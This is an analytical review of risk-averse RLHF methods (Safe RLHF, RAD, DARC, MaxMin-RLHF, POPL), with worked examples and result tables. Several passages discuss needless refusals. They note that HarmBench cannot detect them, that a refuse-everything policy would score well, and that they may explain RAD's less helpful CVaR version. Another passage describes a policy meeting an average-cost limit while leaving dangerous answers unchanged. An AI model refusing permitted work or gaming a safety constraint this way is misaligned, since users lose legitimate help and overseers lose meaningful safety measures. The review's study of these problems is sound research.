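Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. The policy then maximizes reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, the policy can meet it by making harmless answers safer while leaving a few dangerous ones unchanged.

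To prevent this, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if each of its quantiles is at least as high. High costs are bad, so the aim is for the reference model's costs to dominate those of the trained policy. Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), requires

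average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_policy(q)) ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the q quantile of the cost, and κ is the required improvement.

The constraint doesn't enforce dominance, because quantiles at which the policy is worse than the reference model don't affect it. Suppose three policies each have five equally likely costs.

| Policy | Costs | Average cost | RAD's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | – |
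| A | −12, −10, −2, 2, 8 | −2.8 | 3.6 |
| B | −6, −4, −1, 1, 2 | −1.6 | 1.6 |

The reference model's costs dominate those of B but not those of A, whose worst output is more harmful than anything the reference model writes. Yet with κ = 3, A meets the constraint and B doesn't. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold in full only if the policy is nowhere worse than the reference model, and say that training typically comes close to meeting this condition.

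RAD can also weight the quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst fifth of outcomes, A's measure falls to 0 and B's rises to 2. The paper tests seven weightings. One is uniform, one (VaR) concentrates around the 90% quantile of cost, one (CVaR) covers the worst 10%, and the other four give gradually more weight to worse outcomes.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The cost model used in training also classified responses to new BeaverTails prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' responses to HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial harmful requests, to decide which was less harmful. The last column gives the share of HarmBench prompts on which each version of RAD won and lost against Safe RLHF, with the rest being ties.

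| Policy | Safe responses | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% / 29% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25% / 26% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% / 21% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% / 20% |

Before reinforcement learning, 55% of responses were safe. Chittepu and colleagues say that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but its uniform and VaR versions produced fewer. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weightings have the clearest leads. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

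The uniform version of RAD is a better baseline than Safe RLHF for measuring the effect of weighting the tail, because Safe RLHF used a different training algorithm. In the uniform version, 92% of responses were safe, compared with 96% or 97% in four of the other versions. But the uniform version's result varied by about five points between its three runs, which is as large as the difference between it and those four versions.

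The CVaR version had the most safe responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, presumably because its constraint ignores everything except the worst tenth. According to the training reward model, the CVaR, linear and VaR versions gave less helpful answers than Safe RLHF more often than not. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

### Choosing among finished responses

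*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and applies risk aversion when choosing a response. It draws several candidates for a prompt, collects several scores for each and picks the candidate with the best entropic risk value. A variant, DARC-ε, considers all candidates within 0.25 of the best value and picks the one whose scores vary least.

In the main human test, five people rated each response to prompts from MT-Bench. Some of the ratings were used to select responses, and the rest to evaluate the selection.

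| Method | Average rating | Standard deviation across raters | Average on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε improved all three measures, apparently without lowering average quality. This is surprising because best-of-n picks the response with the highest estimated average, so it could trail by half a point only if its estimates were poor. Some of DARC's advantage may therefore come from avoiding overrated responses rather than from giving weight to dissatisfied raters. The result for caution, Zou and colleagues' version of the penalty on unusual responses that Yu, Wu and Block proposed, supports this reading. Caution does not account for disagreement among people, yet its average rating and spread are almost the same as DARC's.

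The size of the gain is also uncertain. DARC-ε's gain over best-of-n is 0.52 points in the main results but averages only 0.13 points in an appendix, which makes a prompt-by-prompt comparison of what Zou and colleagues describe as the same ratings. In that comparison, DARC-ε did better on 259 prompts, worse on 75 and equally well on 166. It isn't clear why the two gains differ so much.

The last column of the table covers the prompts with the worst average ratings across raters. It shows that DARC has fewer prompts on which the typical rater is unhappy, but doesn't show how the least satisfied rater fares.

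Zou and colleagues report the largest gains where raters had disagreed most about the best-of-n response. Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because with so few raters, a response's ratings can be widely spread by chance, and a replacement's ratings would then usually be less spread out.

For the automated tests, Zou and colleagues define disagreement differently, as the variation in a reward model's score when they rewrite a response in several styles without changing its content. Across two language models and two benchmarks, DARC-ε reduced this variation by 16% to 25% compared with best-of-n, and the average reward fell by 0.07 to 0.14 points. On the fifth of prompts with the most variation, the drop was as large as 0.30 points.

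How much the reward model's score varies with style is a rough guide to how much people disagree about a response. The two had a rank correlation of 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. The model's score varied most for a correct answer to a simple riddle about overtaking a runner, even though all the human raters gave that answer the same score. It hardly varied for a list of ideas for introducing children to famous paintings, though people's ratings of the list differed considerably.

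### Whose objections count

Dorka argues for risk aversion on the grounds that even occasional bad responses can make users unhappy, and that averaging obscures them. Suppose 15% of users find a joke humiliating and rate it −10, while everyone else finds it mildly funny and rates it 3. The average is 1.05, so an ordinary optimizer prefers the joke to a neutral answer worth 0. The 10% quantile is −10, so a risk-averse optimizer rejects the joke.

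The quantile level determines who has this protection. If only 5% of users felt humiliated, the 10% quantile would be 3 and their reaction would have no effect. CVaR at 10% would be −3.5, so it would still rule out the joke. Choosing the level and the measure is partly a decision about how large a group must be before its objections count, which technical results can't settle.

Optimizing a lower quantile protects the people who object to a response, who aren't always those with the most at stake. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant lowers the score by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the rest. The 10% quantile is −1 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out.

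Scoring responses by their lowest ratings also makes it easier for a small group to manipulate the scores. If the lowest tenth of ratings decides a response's score, a tenth of the raters can give a response they oppose the lowest possible score by all rating it as low as possible. If the score is instead the average of all ratings, the same group can shift it by at most a tenth of the rating scale.

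### Caution and blandness

Another objection to penalising disagreement is that many disagreements in the annotation data concern length and format, so the penalty might favour bland responses over safe ones.

Penalizing disagreement among raters can favor a harmful answer when none of them notices the harm. For example, five raters might give a detailed, correct medical answer 9, 9, 9, 5 and 5, because two of them dislike its length, and give a short answer 7 each, without noticing that its recommended dose is dangerous. The detailed answer has the higher average, 7.4 against 7, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 5.2 and leaves the short answer at 7.

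Because Bradley-Terry training can already disfavour divisive responses, adding a penalty may also count the same objections twice.

The evidence on whether this happens in practice is indirect. In DARC's automated tests, the average length of the selected responses hardly changed, so the method didn't simply choose shorter ones. In Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments, the share of distinct words and phrases within a text also stayed about the same. But each answer could use varied wording while every user still got the same cautious style. Detecting this would require comparing answers with each other.

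Three cases that Zou and colleagues present in detail fit the prediction better:

- A user asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates Americans' rights. Best-of-n chose a forceful case against the agency, rated 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a calm legal summary, rated 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7.
- A user asks which of two formulas for transposing a product of matrices is correct. Best-of-n chose a long answer with a worked example, rated 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6. DARC-ε chose a shorter explanation, rated 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7.
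- A user asks for the third verse of a pop song. Best-of-n chose an answer that produced text resembling lyrics, rated 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. DARC-ε chose one that said there was no third verse and declined to reproduce lyrics, rated 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7.

In all three cases, the method favoured the more neutral, shorter or more restrictive response, which most raters also preferred. If the rater numbers refer to the same people throughout, only the rater who liked the political essay and one who valued the detailed proof were less satisfied, by 2 points and 1 point respectively. A consensus style may be what most users want, at least for these questions. An optimizer using accurate average ratings would have made the same choices, so these cases don't show what the penalty adds.

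Zou and colleagues selected these examples, and the appendix containing them includes a citation tag left over from a chatbot, so the quoted comments call for some caution.

Refusals are harder to assess. The song case shows that raters can agree about a refusal, but a penalty on disagreement would discourage the refusals they disagree about. Like the jailbreak pairs, HarmBench can't detect needless refusals, so a policy that refused everything would probably do very well on it. Needless refusals might explain why RAD's CVaR version is less helpful, though other changes could also explain it.

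Applying risk aversion only to harm partly answers the blandness objection. RAD does this with a separate cost model, whereas the reward models in the jailbreak experiment were trained on mixed labels. Disagreement about length shouldn't affect a well-trained cost model, so the policy can still write long or unusual answers. But a cost model gives each response a single number, which ignores disagreement about what is harmful.

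### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from the position that no single reward function can represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Its authors learn a reward function for each group and train one policy to maximize

the lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

They base this on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. They keep a single policy because they think it should respect diverse users without disadvantaging any group, including minorities.

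Multi-objective RLHF, by comparison, maximizes a weighted average of the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025) describes how this becomes the MaxMin objective if an adversary chooses the weights to minimize the average, because the adversary puts all the weight on the worst-off group.

Unlike a lower quantile computed for each response, the MaxMin objective accounts for whether the same group loses every time. Suppose two equally large groups use a chatbot, and on every prompt one group values the response at 2 and the other at 0. The lower quantile of each response is 0 regardless of which group is dissatisfied. A policy that always dissatisfies the same group leaves that group with an average of 0, while a policy that alternates between the groups gives both an average of 1 and therefore scores higher under MaxMin.

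MaxMin requires groups that are known or inferred, and rewards that can be compared between them. Preference comparisons alone are not enough, because they leave the zero point of each group's scores arbitrary, and moving it could change which group is worst off. Developers could fix the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, but a one-point gain would still not be comparable between groups.

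The result can also depend heavily on the groups' starting scores. In the Pell Grant example, MaxMin leaves out the grant if both groups start from 0, because including it would put the high-income students at −1. If low-income students start from −20 because they can't afford college, including the grant raises the lowest score from −20 to −10, so MaxMin includes it.

### Personalization and clarifying questions

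Boldi and colleagues want to avoid a single compromise where possible. Their method, POPL, can produce a set of policies as well as a set of reward functions. A system could then use a few of a new user's choices to select a suitable policy. They also suggest using the set to check that no group does badly under a proposed policy.

Personalization suits disagreements about style particularly well. A user who prefers short answers can have them without affecting anyone else, and a length setting might resolve many of the disputes in the annotation data. Personalization is less suitable when a response could harm other people, since the user's approval doesn't protect them. The political example falls in between. A personalized system might give the first rater the essay that earned a 9, but other people may not want chatbots to write one-sided political arguments for readers who already agree.

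Some disagreement comes from underspecified tasks, and a clarifying question can reveal the missing context before the model answers. A user who asks for "a summary" may want one sentence or two pages, and asking is more reliable than guessing based on other users. However, it delays users who would have been satisfied with the first answer.

Automated judges may discourage clarifying questions, as the judge in *Diverging Preferences* did, and penalizing disagreement could make this worse. In the DARC experiments, a user asked for z − x in terms of y without giving any equation, and one response pointed out that information was missing. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with an average of 0.67 for best-of-n, so DARC would tend to avoid this response even though the question had no definite answer.
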